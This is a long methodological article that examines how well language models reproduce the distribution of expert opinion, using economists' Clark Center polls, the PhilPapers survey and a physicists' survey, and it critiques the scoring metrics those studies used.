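Effective votes measure how independent the errors are, but a test of distributional pluralism needs to know how close the models' votes come to the spread of human answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this with squared distance. A random group of *m* people has an average squared distance of (1 − Σ*p*²)/*m* from the population's shares, the same noise term that the exact correction subtracts. The number of people a panel of models is worth is therefore

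average of (1 − Σ*p*²) / average squared distance of the models' votes

On one dataset, a single random person would have an average squared distance of 0.454, compared with 0.197 for the votes of 32 models, so the models were worth 2.3 people (0.454 / 0.197). On the other two datasets, they were worth 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panel to 64 similar models would add only about 0.04 to 0.12 of a person.

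How many people a panel of models is equivalent to depends on what counts as information. The same panels were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by how varied the models' errors were. Varied errors don't guarantee an accurate distribution, because a panel can be wrong in many different ways.

These numbers might understate how well an assistant can describe the spread of opinion in a field. Each model gave one label per item, with settings that kept its answer as fixed as possible, so all the spread came from differences between models. Asking one model for percentages could work better, as it did with opinion polls. But models were probably trained on far more text about everyday language than about the opinions of security analysts.

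A small human panel also distorts the measurement. When Li and colleagues used only five of the 100 human labels as the standard for each item, the same models' measured variety fell from 4.2–6.5 people to 3.4–4.4. Noise in the five labels shifted every model's apparent error in the same direction, which made their errors look more alike.

An even split can score well on effective sample size too. In the earlier example of 20 experts who split 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, the even split's corrected squared distance was 0.063. The estimate of 1 − Σ*p*² is 0.737, and dividing this by 0.063 makes the even split worth about 12 experts. With only one question, the true number could be anywhere from about five upwards, so estimating effective sample size reliably takes many questions.

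### Testing a model against its own answers

An organiser who adds a model's simulated answers to a panel can no longer use that panel to test the model fairly. If the model supplies a share *s* of the reference distribution, the total variation distance between the model and the reference is (1 − *s*) times the distance between the model and the real respondents. Adding 20 simulated answers to 20 real ones therefore halves the model's apparent error, and adding 1,000 cuts it to about 2% of its real size, however poorly the model matches the experts.

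Filling the panel with one model's answers and testing a different model only partly solves the problem, because models from different developers make similar mistakes. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark for this reason. Some of its reference answers were ones that GPT-4o and Claude agreed on, and the panel included models from both families.

Asking the model for more varied personas doesn't make its answers more like independent evidence. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for marketing researchers, points out that any variety that comes from the prompt is the researcher's choice, so it leaves out differences that nobody anticipated. If an organiser tells a model to make a third of the analysts sceptical, the result may look like a divided profession even though the organiser chose that proportion.

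Model answers can also get into a panel without the organiser's knowledge. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) documents AI-written replies in two real surveys. If three of 20 respondents copied the tested model's answers, the model's apparent distance from the panel would be 15% smaller than its distance from the other 17. The organiser can ask respondents not to use AI assistants and check for suspiciously similar written answers, but has no way to detect copied tick-box answers.

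### Using models to pilot the questions

Models are more useful for testing a survey before it goes out. Experts in a small field may tolerate only one questionnaire on a subject, and a badly worded question wastes the time of everyone who answers it. In *LLM-Mirror*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) propose simulated respondents for pre-testing because revising a survey over several rounds takes a lot of work. Giarimpampa and colleagues also recommend models for piloting and suggesting hypotheses, but not as replacements for experts.

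A further check might catch flaws in their own questionnaire, which they piloted with one internal reviewer. In one item, respondents rate how strongly they agree that AI tools "affect workload". An analyst who thinks the tools save time and another who thinks they create extra work could both agree strongly. The options for experience include 3–5 years and 5–10 years, so somebody with exactly five years fits both.

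An organiser could ask several models to explain what each question means, name a reasonable answer that none of the options covers, and describe two people who would tick the same box for opposite reasons. In the lie-detection survey, this might have shown that "work reliably" was ambiguous. The organiser can judge each suggestion herself without knowing how well the model represents the field, and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of her time.

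If a model finds no fault with the questions, that is weaker evidence, because it may miss a distinction that matters only to insiders. It is therefore worth asking two or three experts to try the questions too, even if that leaves fewer for the panel. The organiser should not pilot with the model she plans to test, since the wording might end up suiting that model better than others. She should also keep the pilot's simulated answers out of the reference distribution.

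## Economists: a standing panel of named experts

Some of the best-known economists in the United States and Europe have been answering short polls under their own names for years, whereas security analysts are hard to survey even once. The polls cover hundreds of questions, with about 40 answers to each. The largest study to compare language models with these economists scored the models on whether they gave the most common answer, so we can learn much more from it about majority views than about the spread of opinion.

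### How the panels vote

The University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, set up the first panel in 2011 as the IGM Economic Experts Panel. The school's Clark Center for Global Markets now runs an American, a European and a finance panel. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes all members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities. The European panel started with 50 economists from 27 institutions.

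Members receive each statement by email and, as Chicago Booth explains, may consult any sources before they vote. One recent statement on the Clark Center's website was that stopping large investors from buying single-family homes would make home ownership measurably more affordable. Members choose one of five answers, ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or select "no opinion". According to the website Adam Smith, Esq., the middle answer, "uncertain", is for members who know the subject and find the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" is for those who don't feel qualified to judge. Members also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment.

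The organisers take more care over wording than most small surveys can. Members usually see a draft and can point out problems, as Gordon and Dahl (2013) explain in *Views among Economists*. Since September 2022, the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has used only two words for the size of an effect. "Measurable" means its direction is clear, and "substantial" means it is large enough to matter.

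Some poll questions are still ambiguous. One European poll asked whether AI would reduce the earnings of many high-skilled workers, and Antoinette Schoar of MIT commented that the answer depends on where you draw the line for "high skilled". The Clark Center publishes such comments, so a tester can use them to identify questions that experts may have interpreted differently.

### What a long record of votes adds

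Gordon and Dahl had the same named people's answers to 80 questions, so they could distinguish an expert who often disagrees with her colleagues from one who happened to disagree once, which a one-off survey can't do. After they merged the strong answers with the ordinary ones, 30% of votes differed from the most common answer, but only 6% directly opposed it.

They then tested whether members differed only by chance, as they would if everyone had the same probability of giving each answer to a question. The members differed far more than that (*p* below 0.001). Some regularly disagreed with the majority, and others were often uncertain. But Gordon and Dahl found no opposing camps.

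Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, found more structure in a longer record of 241 questions up to 2018. They used principal component analysis to find the single scale that best accounts for who votes with whom. It ran from support for free markets to support for government intervention. They calculated the scale separately for the earlier and later questions, and the scores of the 29 economists who appeared in both sets had a correlation of 0.85. Members' positions on the scale were therefore stable over time, although the scale explained only 9% to 14% of the variation in votes. This doesn't contradict Gordon and Dahl, since people can be spread along a scale without forming camps.

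The American panel began with 41 people and later added ten to make up for those who had left or stopped answering. A shift in its results over the years may therefore come from new members rather than from anyone changing their mind.

### Fifteen models, one answer each

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 885 propositions that the three panels voted on between November 2011 and January 2026, along with 45,983 responses from 179 experts. They put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

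Gürdal and Torul told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of the five answers, justify the choice in a sentence or two and rate its confidence. They used a single prompt and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. They acknowledge that they can't tell from this design how much the wording of the prompt mattered, and Libovický's results suggest that it could matter a lot.

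Their main score is the share of propositions on which a model chose the modal answer, the one that more experts chose than any other. It ranged from 45% to 65%. They also counted near matches, in which the model was at most one step away on the scale:

| Model | Exact match | Exact or near match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% |
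| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% |

"Strongly agree" made up only 0.1% of the models' answers, compared with 13.1% of the experts' responses, so nearly every model missed the modal answer when it was "strongly agree". Answering "agree" in those cases still counts as a near match, but near matches are too lenient to be impressive. A model that answered "agree" to everything would get a near match whenever the modal answer was "strongly agree", "agree" or "uncertain".

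The models also made larger errors where the experts were divided. Gürdal and Torul found that the average distance between the models' answers and the experts' most common answer rose by about 0.22 steps when the standard deviation of the experts' votes rose by half a step. Controlling for disagreement and uncertainty among the experts removed about three quarters of an apparent trend toward slightly worse performance on recent questions.

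Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. That may be true, but the modal answer is also a less reliable standard when experts disagree. Each proposition has about 43 votes. If 40% of a profession would answer "agree" and 35% "uncertain", then "uncertain" would get more votes than "agree" in about a third of random panels of that size. A model that answered "agree" would then be marked wrong because of who was on the panel.

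### Why the score rewards siding with the majority

The experts chose the modal answer 52.4% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 63.6% of the time. The experts scored lower because they disagreed with each other, and a test of distributional pluralism is supposed to measure that disagreement. GPT-5.2 therefore didn't describe the panel better than its members did, despite its higher score.

A hypothetical sixteenth model that drew its answers at random in the panel's true proportions would have perfect distributional pluralism. It would match the modal answer 52.4% of the time on average, as the experts do, and would rank fourteenth out of 16, ahead of only DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4.1. A model that always gave the modal answer would score 100% while showing no spread.

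Total variation distance gives a very different picture. A model that always gives the same answer to a question puts all its weight on one option, so its distance from the panel is

TV = 1 − (share of the panel that chose the model's answer)

If 24 of 40 economists agree with a proposition and the model does too, the distance is 0.40. Across all the propositions, the modal answer's average share is 52.4%, so even a model that always matched the modal answer would be about 0.48 away from the panel on average. None of the 15 models can have done better, because no answer has a larger share than the modal one. The noise floor for 43 people is only about 0.11 on a fairly divided question.

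The prompt never asked about the spread, so this doesn't show that the models couldn't report it. If asked, they might have stated the percentages quite accurately, as models often did for opinion polls.

Comparing the models with individual members shows the same pull towards the majority. For eight of the 15 models, the expert whose votes correlated most strongly with the model's was Raj Chetty of Harvard. pstblog's *explore igmforum* (2016) calculated how far members usually were from the panel's median answer and listed Chetty among the four closest. The eight models may therefore match him because they vote like a typical member, rather than because he influenced the training text.

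All 15 models were also less likely to match more confident experts, by an average of 1.85 percentage points for each additional point of confidence. Gürdal and Torul say this is because very confident experts tend to hold minority views.

Asking many models doesn't restore the missing spread of opinion. Two models gave different answers to the same proposition 31% of the time on average, while two experts did so 61% of the time. For the one-third of propositions that most divided the experts, the figures were 39% and 69%. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as often as models from the same company, much as Kohli found in labelling tasks.

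### Removing the abstentions

Gürdal and Torul's percentages for the experts include 17.9% who abstained or had no opinion, an option that the prompt didn't offer to the models. To compare like with like, divide each of the other human percentages by 0.821, the share of responses that were one of the five answers:

| Answer | Experts, as published | Experts, without abstentions | Average of 15 models |
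|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | – | 0% |

Without abstentions, the total variation distance between the experts and the models falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so about a quarter of the apparent gap came from an option the models couldn't choose. Gürdal and Torul describe the models' rate of "agree" as nearly double the experts', but with abstentions excluded it is about one and a half times as high. The gap for "strongly agree" widens, and the models use "uncertain" only half as often as the experts.

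Other researchers treat abstentions differently. Gordon and Dahl counted "no opinion" as "uncertain" because the two answers had similar patterns, and assumed that members who didn't answer were just busy. Kozlowski and Van Gunten left out "no opinion" because it comes with no confidence rating. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* groups "uncertain", "no opinion" and non-responses from experts into one category, for people who expressed no opinion.

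The choice affects the result, because the distance would stay at 0.40 if all the abstentions counted as "uncertain". But the 17.9% probably includes members who never replied, because the data have about 52 entries per proposition, roughly the size of a whole panel. In the European poll on AI and high-skilled workers, 17 of the 50 members didn't answer, and they probably weren't all uncertain.

Leaving abstentions out seems best here, because the models had to pick one of the five answers. But this assumes that the missing members would have voted like the others, which may be wrong. A tester with access to the individual votes could keep "no opinion" as a sixth answer, offer it to the model too, and leave out only members who didn't reply.

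Abstentions may also distort comparisons between groups of experts. Gürdal and Torul found that most of the models were about two percentage points more likely to match a Nobel laureate than another member. That analysis appears to include all 45,983 entries, and no model can match an abstention. If a model matched 45% of the votes cast in both groups, but laureates abstained 14% of the time and other members 18%, its overall match rates would be 38.7% and 36.9%, a gap of 1.8 points caused entirely by abstentions.

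### Why pooled percentages can't show the spread on one question

The table pools the answers to all 885 propositions, which hides the spread of opinion on each one. If 40 economists all agree with one proposition and all disagree with another, the pooled result is half "agree" and half "disagree", the same as if they had split 20–20 on both. A model that disagreed with the first proposition and agreed with the second would match those pooled percentages exactly, despite contradicting all 40 economists both times.

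In the real data, pooling answers across propositions can be misleading. With abstentions removed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pooled answers are only 0.18 away from the experts', but its average distance on individual propositions must be at least about 0.48. The same minimum applies to every other model.

Pooling also makes the high rate of "agree" hard to interpret. If experts split 60–40 in favour of "agree" on every proposition, a model that always gave the most common answer would answer "agree" every time. The excess would come from asking for a single answer, even if the model could report the exact split. The rarity of "strongly agree" is more informative, because an answer that rarely appears in the pool can't be common on many individual propositions.

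A fair test would have the model estimate what percentage of the panel chose each answer. It would then measure the distance between the estimated and actual percentages for each proposition, and average those distances. It should also include a baseline that gives the pooled human percentages (16%, 41%, 26%, 14% and 4%) for every proposition, which would serve the same purpose as a shuffled baseline.

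### Reading a distribution from the model's reasoning

Gürdal and Torul did try to get a distribution for each proposition, from the sentence or two that each model wrote to justify its answer. They adapted a method called Semantic Similarity Rating, which has three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes five reference justifications for each proposition, one for each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".
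2. An embedding model turns every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity between the model's justification and each reference measures how alike they are.
3. A formula called a softmax turns the five similarities into percentages. It divides each similarity by a constant, here 0.01, takes the exponential and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

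Suppose a justification's similarity to the reference is 0.80 for "strongly agree", 0.81 for "agree", 0.79 for "uncertain", 0.75 for "disagree" and 0.74 for "strongly disagree". The formula gives 24%, 66%, 9% and almost nothing for the last two. With a constant of 0.02, the first three would be 30%, 49% and 18%. Gürdal and Torul report that their main findings hold for moderate changes in the constant, but the percentages for a single proposition depend heavily on it.

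With this method, "strongly agree" averaged 22.3% and "strongly disagree" 13.9%. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' reasoning contains strong convictions that don't appear in their votes, probably because training rewards neutral answers.

A simpler explanation is that the method is noisy. A text that rejects a proposition can share most of its vocabulary with one that supports it, so the embedding model may put them close together. Every model's correlation with the experts' average answers was lower when the researchers used the reasoning instead of the vote, falling from 0.73 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2. Noise would lower the correlation, but so would reasoning that really differs from the experts'.

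The method did worse than the votes on individual propositions, but its pooled percentages were closer to the experts' (without abstentions), at a distance of 0.23 compared with 0.30 for the votes. An even split would have scored 0.26.

The method is also circular, as Gürdal and Torul acknowledge, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the references and was one of the models they tested. Its justifications may resemble the references in style as well as in content. It had the smallest average gap between its votes and the positions read from its reasoning, and it rose from seventh place on exact matches to third. These results are consistent with an unfair advantage but don't prove there was one. Economists or a model outside the test could write the references instead. The match rates based on votes don't have this problem.

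Even with perfect references, the percentages would not describe a population. If a justification falls halfway between "agree" and "uncertain", its position is ambiguous, which doesn't mean that half of economists agree and half are uncertain.

### Who gets invited

The panel's founders argued that about 40 opinions are enough to reflect a broader population if the sample is representative. They invited distinguished economists with an interest in public policy rather than drawing names at random, and deliberately included Democrats, Republicans and independents, as well as older and younger scholars.

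This makes the panel more varied, but it doesn't put views in the right proportions. Weighting by party could correct the proportions, but Bet On It's *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* reports that there is no public data on the members' politics. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* criticises Gordon and Dahl for treating consensus among 41 selected people as consensus among economists in general.

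Kozlowski and Van Gunten accept that neither the panel's members nor its questions are representative of the discipline. Some questions seem intended to show that economists agree on basic theory. A model's match rate could therefore change if the organisers asked fewer easy questions, even if the model stayed the same.

Gürdal and Torul's prompt adds to the mismatch because it described "an expert academic economist", while the panel is made up of senior professors at a few elite departments. If the two groups hold different views, a model that answered correctly for the first would score lower when compared with the second. A tester using this panel should name it in the prompt and draw conclusions only about its members.

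### When the answers are already public

The Clark Center publishes everything a model would need to memorise. Its online library contains all of its past American and European polls. Each member also has a page, such as *Kjetil Storesletten*, that lists their votes and confidence next to the panel's medians. There are copies elsewhere too. In 2015, elidourado posted *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015*, a file of propositions with members' names, votes and comments.

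As with Pew's polls, a model might reproduce these votes from its training data. Gürdal and Torul tested for this by checking whether a model's errors jumped at its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. They compared propositions from the 18 months before the cutoff with those from the 18 months after. Only two older models had enough propositions from after their cutoffs for the test.

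The average error rose by 0.213 steps on the answer scale for Gemini 1.5 Pro (*p* = 0.028) and fell by 0.053 for Claude 3 Haiku, a change that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.664). Gürdal and Torul see this difference as a sign that some models rely on memorised material more than others, but they warn that the Haiku result doesn't prove that Haiku can generalise.

The evidence for a difference between the two models is weak. The *p*-values imply a 95% interval for Haiku from about −0.29 to 0.19, so Haiku's jump could be almost as large as the one estimated for Gemini. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them has a *p*-value of about 0.09.

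A jump in a model's errors at its training cutoff wouldn't prove that it had memorised the votes either. In early 2026, the American panel voted on how the US intervention in Venezuela would affect oil prices and economic growth. A model whose training ended before the intervention might do badly because it doesn't know what happened. The absence of a jump wouldn't rule out memorisation, because web pages about an event keep appearing for years. A model may have read much less about polls from just before its cutoff than about older ones, which would make its errors grow gradually.

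A standing panel allows a cleaner test because it keeps producing new propositions. A tester could give each one to several models on the day it goes out to members and save their predictions before the votes appear. Including a summary of recent news in the prompt would reduce the problem of events missing from the models' training data. At the panels' average rate of about 60 propositions a year, collecting a useful number would take a year or more, but no model could have had access to the votes.

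## Philosophers: correct averages and missing disagreement

The economists' votes can test whether a model's answers reflect how opinion divides on each question. Surveys of philosophers can also test whether its answers reflect which views go together. For example, philosophers who believe in God are less likely than their colleagues to think that the mind is purely physical. A model's answers could match the percentages on both questions without reflecting that connection.

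Two studies simulated hundreds of experts one at a time, and their results seem to conflict. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, concluded that simulated philosophers disagree with each other far too little. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reported that simulated physicists and philosophers of science closely resemble the real ones.

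### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

PhilPapers is an online index of philosophical writing. Bourget and Chalmers ran its first survey in 2009 and a larger one in 2020. The sampling frame for the 2020 survey contained 7,685 philosophers. It covered the regular staff of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, plus philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

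The survey had 100 questions, on subjects from free will to eating meat. Everyone received the same 40 main questions and a random ten of the other 60, and could then answer the rest. Respondents could accept or lean toward a view, or judge each listed view separately. They could also write in an alternative, or say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that they didn't know the subject well enough.

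A single question can have several defensible reference distributions. On the question about the main theories of ethics, 37% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, while 18% gave other answers. These shares add up to 118% because some people endorsed more than one theory, but total variation distance needs shares that add up to 100%. A tester could count only people who endorsed a single theory toward that theory's share and put those who endorsed a combination, about 15%, in a separate category. Virtue ethics then gets 25%, and consequentialism (21%) moves ahead of deontology (20%).

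The published results count "too unclear" as an "other" answer but leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the subject. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, 39% of the remaining respondents favour two boxes, compared with 23% of all respondents. A prompt should therefore specify which group the model has to describe.

### Simulating 277 philosophers

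The survey was anonymous by default, so Shi and Haupt used public profiles on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers linked to PhilPapers. They found 277 people whose profiles listed their background and some of their answers. Each prompt described one person's employer, doctorate, specialisations and interests, then asked one survey question. The seven models were GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, three small open models, and a retrained version of one of those three, Llama 3.1 8B. The temperature was zero, as in the study of economists.

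Shi and Haupt coded the answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", with "lean against" at 0.25, "agnostic" at 0.5 and "lean toward" at 0.75. The manuscript's main results are:

| Source | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between a profile detail and a view | Variation explained by six scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 | 28.9% |
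| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 0.028 | 0.71 | 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 | 29.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 | 29.5% |

The philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. The project page gives somewhat different figures, 0.071 for the philosophers and 0.020 to 0.040 for the models, but the philosophers' variance is still higher. Claude assigned every philosopher the same answer on ten of the questions.

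But variance also depends on how strongly people express their views. If ten philosophers accept a view and ten reject it, the variance is 0.25, but it drops to 0.0625 if ten lean toward the view and ten lean against it. Qwen chose "lean toward" 54.5% of the time, so part of its low variance may come from mild answers rather than false agreement. The simulated economists similarly avoided "strongly agree".

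Missing answers also make the comparison less certain. Only 19% of the possible human answers were available, or about 53 per question. Between 30% and 64% of the models' answers were missing too, which Shi and Haupt attribute to refusals and replies in the wrong format. But they report that they could read every reply from the three commercial models, yet more than half of those models' answers were missing.

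The models predicted individuals' answers poorly. On average across the models, the root-mean-square error ranged from 0.11 on whether other minds exist to 0.49 on whether to choose immortality. Shi and Haupt suggest that models do best where the profession has a consensus, but any method would, because there is less variation to predict. If you predicted the real average answer for every philosopher, your error would be the square root of the variance, which is about 0.04 for other minds and 0.41 for arguments for God's existence. The models' errors were 0.11 and 0.45. This baseline uses the real average, which the models didn't have, but it uses nothing about the individual, while the models had a full professional profile.

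### Specialists who all agree

The models greatly exaggerated how far a philosopher's specialisation determines her views. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with holding the "biological view" of personal identity, that a person is a living organism. The full survey found no significant link between the two. GPT-5.1's correlation between specialising in logic and accepting logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic, was 0.89. Shi and Haupt suspect that the models rely on word associations, and both examples fit that explanation well.

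GPT-5.1's answers seem to overstate even a correlation that the manuscript counts as accurate, the one between specializing in the philosophy of religion and believing in God. In the survey, 78% of these specialists believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Given how many respondents believe in God overall, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.4, whereas the correlation in GPT-5.1's answers was 0.88. The manuscript's figure of 0.29 for the strongest such correlation in the full survey is therefore probably too low.

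Some exaggeration would occur even if a model's estimates of the shares were exact. Suppose half of all philosophers specialise in a subject, and 60% of the specialists and 40% of the others accept some view. The correlation between specialising and accepting the view is 0.2. A model that gives each person the most likely answer for their profile will show every specialist accepting the view and everyone else rejecting it. The correlation rises to 1, while the overall share who accept the view stays at 50%.

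Because the temperature was zero, the study can't separate this effect from the model wrongly representing specialists as unanimous. Asking the model what percentage of specialists accept the view would help. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature, which Shi and Haupt suggest for future work, would also help.

They also report that 13% to 18% of the models' correlations between profile details and views were statistically significant, compared with about 5% of the philosophers'. Sample size accounts for some of that gap. With 53 answers, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant, but GPT-5.1 gave roughly 136 answers per question, so 0.17 is enough. The philosophers' average absolute correlation was 0.099, slightly higher than GPT-5.1's 0.085, and chance alone would produce about 0.11 with 53 people. The very strong correlations are therefore better evidence of stereotyping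 than the number of significant ones.

### Right percentages, wrong combinations

A model can match the percentages on every question and still be wrong about which people hold which views. Suppose the 20 lie-detection researchers answer yes or no to two statements: that their method works on today's AI systems, and that it will work on much more capable ones. Ten say yes to each. Here is how the answers combine, with two models that each simulate 20 researchers:

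| Source | Yes to both | Only today | Only later | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both models have a total variation distance of zero from the panel on each statement, but the distance over the four combinations of answers is 0.30 for model A and 0.20 for model B. On the panel, seven out of ten researchers who think the method works now expect it to keep working. A journalist relying on model A would conclude that all of them do, and one relying on model B would conclude that only half do.

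Shi and Haupt tested this much as Libovický did with national surveys, by checking whether the same pairs of questions were strongly related in the philosophers' answers and in each model's. A score of 1 would mean an identical pattern, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.156. (Another table in the manuscript gives it 0.108.)

A perfect model would also have scored well below 1, because few philosophers answered both questions in any pair. If the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15 and about 20 people answered each pair, a perfect model would score about 0.55. The models probably get the pattern wrong, but a score of 0.156 makes them look worse than they are.

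The last column of the first table comes from principal component analysis, the method that produced the free-market scale for the economists. Six scales accounted for more of the variation in every model's answers than in the philosophers' answers. Shi and Haupt take this as evidence that the models' answers differ along fewer dimensions than the philosophers' do. The philosophers' main scale combined questions about logic, metaphysics and the mind, while the main scales for GPT-4o and Claude were mostly about consciousness.

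They then retrained Llama with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. In each pair, the preferred answer was a real philosopher's and the other was its opposite. The 3,434 examples came from 226 philosophers' answers to the 2009 survey.

Retraining brought the overall mix of weak and strong correlations closer to the philosophers'. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions fell from 0.155 to 0.062. But this measure doesn't reflect which questions are correlated with each other. The score for matching the right pairs rose only from 0.064 to 0.083.

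Meanwhile, Llama's answers became less varied. Their average entropy fell by 8.6%, and the number of questions on which every simulated philosopher gave the same answer rose from seven to 15. Some of the lost variety may have been in "combination of views" replies, which the researchers threw out as invalid. The retrained model gave 2,312 of these, up from 686. Real philosophers often endorse combinations, as they did on the ethics question.

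### A close match for physicists

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used an earlier survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (seems entirely wrong) to 100 (seems exactly right). Most of the statements, such as "Electrons exist," concern scientific realism, the view that successful science describes what the world is like.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to answer as each person in turn. The prompt for each physicist gave their field, their experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, and basic or applied. The prompt for each philosopher gave their position in the debate, which nearly gives away the answer.

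The simulated physicists' average rating differed from the real physicists' average by 8.4 points per statement. The gap for the philosophers was 8.9 points, no smaller despite the extra help. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about as well on the physicists as GPT-3.5 Turbo, with gaps of 8.6 and 8.5 points. The models were fairly good at averages, but some gaps were large. The largest, 24.6 points, was on whether general relativity is only a tool for making predictions.

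Both studies found that simulated experts disagree less than real ones. In the paper that reports a close match, the standard deviation of the real physicists' ratings was 14.7 points larger than that of the simulated physicists' ratings, and the difference for philosophers of science was 12.2 points. If the real physicists had spread their ratings evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be about 29 and the simulated physicists' would be about 14, giving the simulated ratings roughly a quarter of the variance. This paper may therefore have found a bigger loss of disagreement than Shi and Haupt did.

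Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that a human judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart, because their error bars overlap. But those bars show how much individuals differ, so they overlap whenever people disagree a lot. A judge who saw all 384 ratings of a statement would have a good chance of telling the populations apart, because the simulated ratings formed a bell shape around the average, while the real ones were either spread across the scale or bunched near one end. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also acknowledge that the match for individuals can be limited.

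The study also includes a coherence score, which measures how views combine. Someone who agrees with every realist statement and rejects every statement that treats theories as mere tools gets the maximum of 50. The models scored 7.7 points higher than the physicists and 5.0 points higher than the philosophers, which seems to fit Shi and Haupt's finding that simulated people are too predictable.

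However, the coherence score is 50 minus the standard deviation of a person's ratings, after reversing the ratings of anti-realist statements. Someone who answers 50 to everything has a standard deviation of zero and so gets the highest possible score without taking a position. The models' milder ratings could therefore explain part of their lead. The models also gave all 30 ratings in a single reply, so they could fit later ratings to earlier ones, whereas Shi and Haupt's prompts had one question each.

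### Too few people for each combination

A small panel provides much less information about combinations of answers than about single questions. The panel of 20 can rule out model A, because six of its members hold combinations that model A predicts nobody holds. It can't rule out model B, whose distance of 0.20 could easily be chance because the noise floor over the four combinations is about 0.15. The 95% interval for the panel's correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.05 to 0.72, which includes model B's correlation of zero. In a large field, estimating this correlation to within 0.1 would take about 270 people.

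Longer answer scales make this problem worse. Two questions with five options each have 25 possible combinations, so a panel of 20 has less than one person per combination. If all 25 were equally common in the field, a random panel would include only about 14 of them, and even a perfect model would be 0.44 away from the panel on average.

Searching a questionnaire for interesting connections also risks finding correlations that arose by chance. Thirty questions make 435 pairs. Even if no two questions were related, about 22 pairs would show a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.44 on a panel of 20.

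A tester with a small panel should choose two or three pairs of questions in advance and merge the answers into "agree" and "everything else". She can then ask the model, for example, what share of the researchers who think the method works today expect it to work later. If seven of the ten panelists who think it works today expect it to work later, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, which is wide but still excludes a model's answer of 100%.

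### Checking the 277 against the 1,785

The 277 philosophers chose to put their views on a public profile, so they may not be typical. This can be checked against a much larger survey that asked the same questions.

Shi and Haupt found that 73.8% of their sample was North American, compared with 50.4% of the survey's respondents. The shares of the main specialisations were within eight percentage points of the survey's. The regional difference probably matters little. If North Americans differed from everyone else by ten points on some question, their overrepresentation would shift the result by only 2.3 points.

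A tester can then compare the answers. About 52% of the survey's respondents favour physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. With 53 answers, the smaller sample's figure could range from about 39% to 65% by chance, so one question can reveal only a very large bias. Averaging the corrected squared distance over all 100 questions would detect much smaller biases.

The survey also shows that choosing which questions to answer can bias the results. Among the people randomly assigned the question about immortality, 37% said they would choose to live forever. With volunteers included, the figure was 43%. The 277 answered only a fifth of the questions on average, presumably ones they cared about. People who display a view publicly may also hold it more firmly than most, which would raise the human variance and make the models look worse. One could test this with the survey's counts of "accept"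 and "lean toward".

Relationships between answers need checking too. In the sample of 277, specialists in ancient philosophy were only 1.9 points more likely than others to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the difference averaged 68.9 points, so Shi and Haupt list it among the effects that the models may have invented. But the sample figure rests on fewer than five of these specialists, so each one's answer changes the group's percentage by at least 25 points. In the full survey the difference is 26 points, which suggests that the models exaggerated a real tendency to more than two and a half times its size rather than inventing one.

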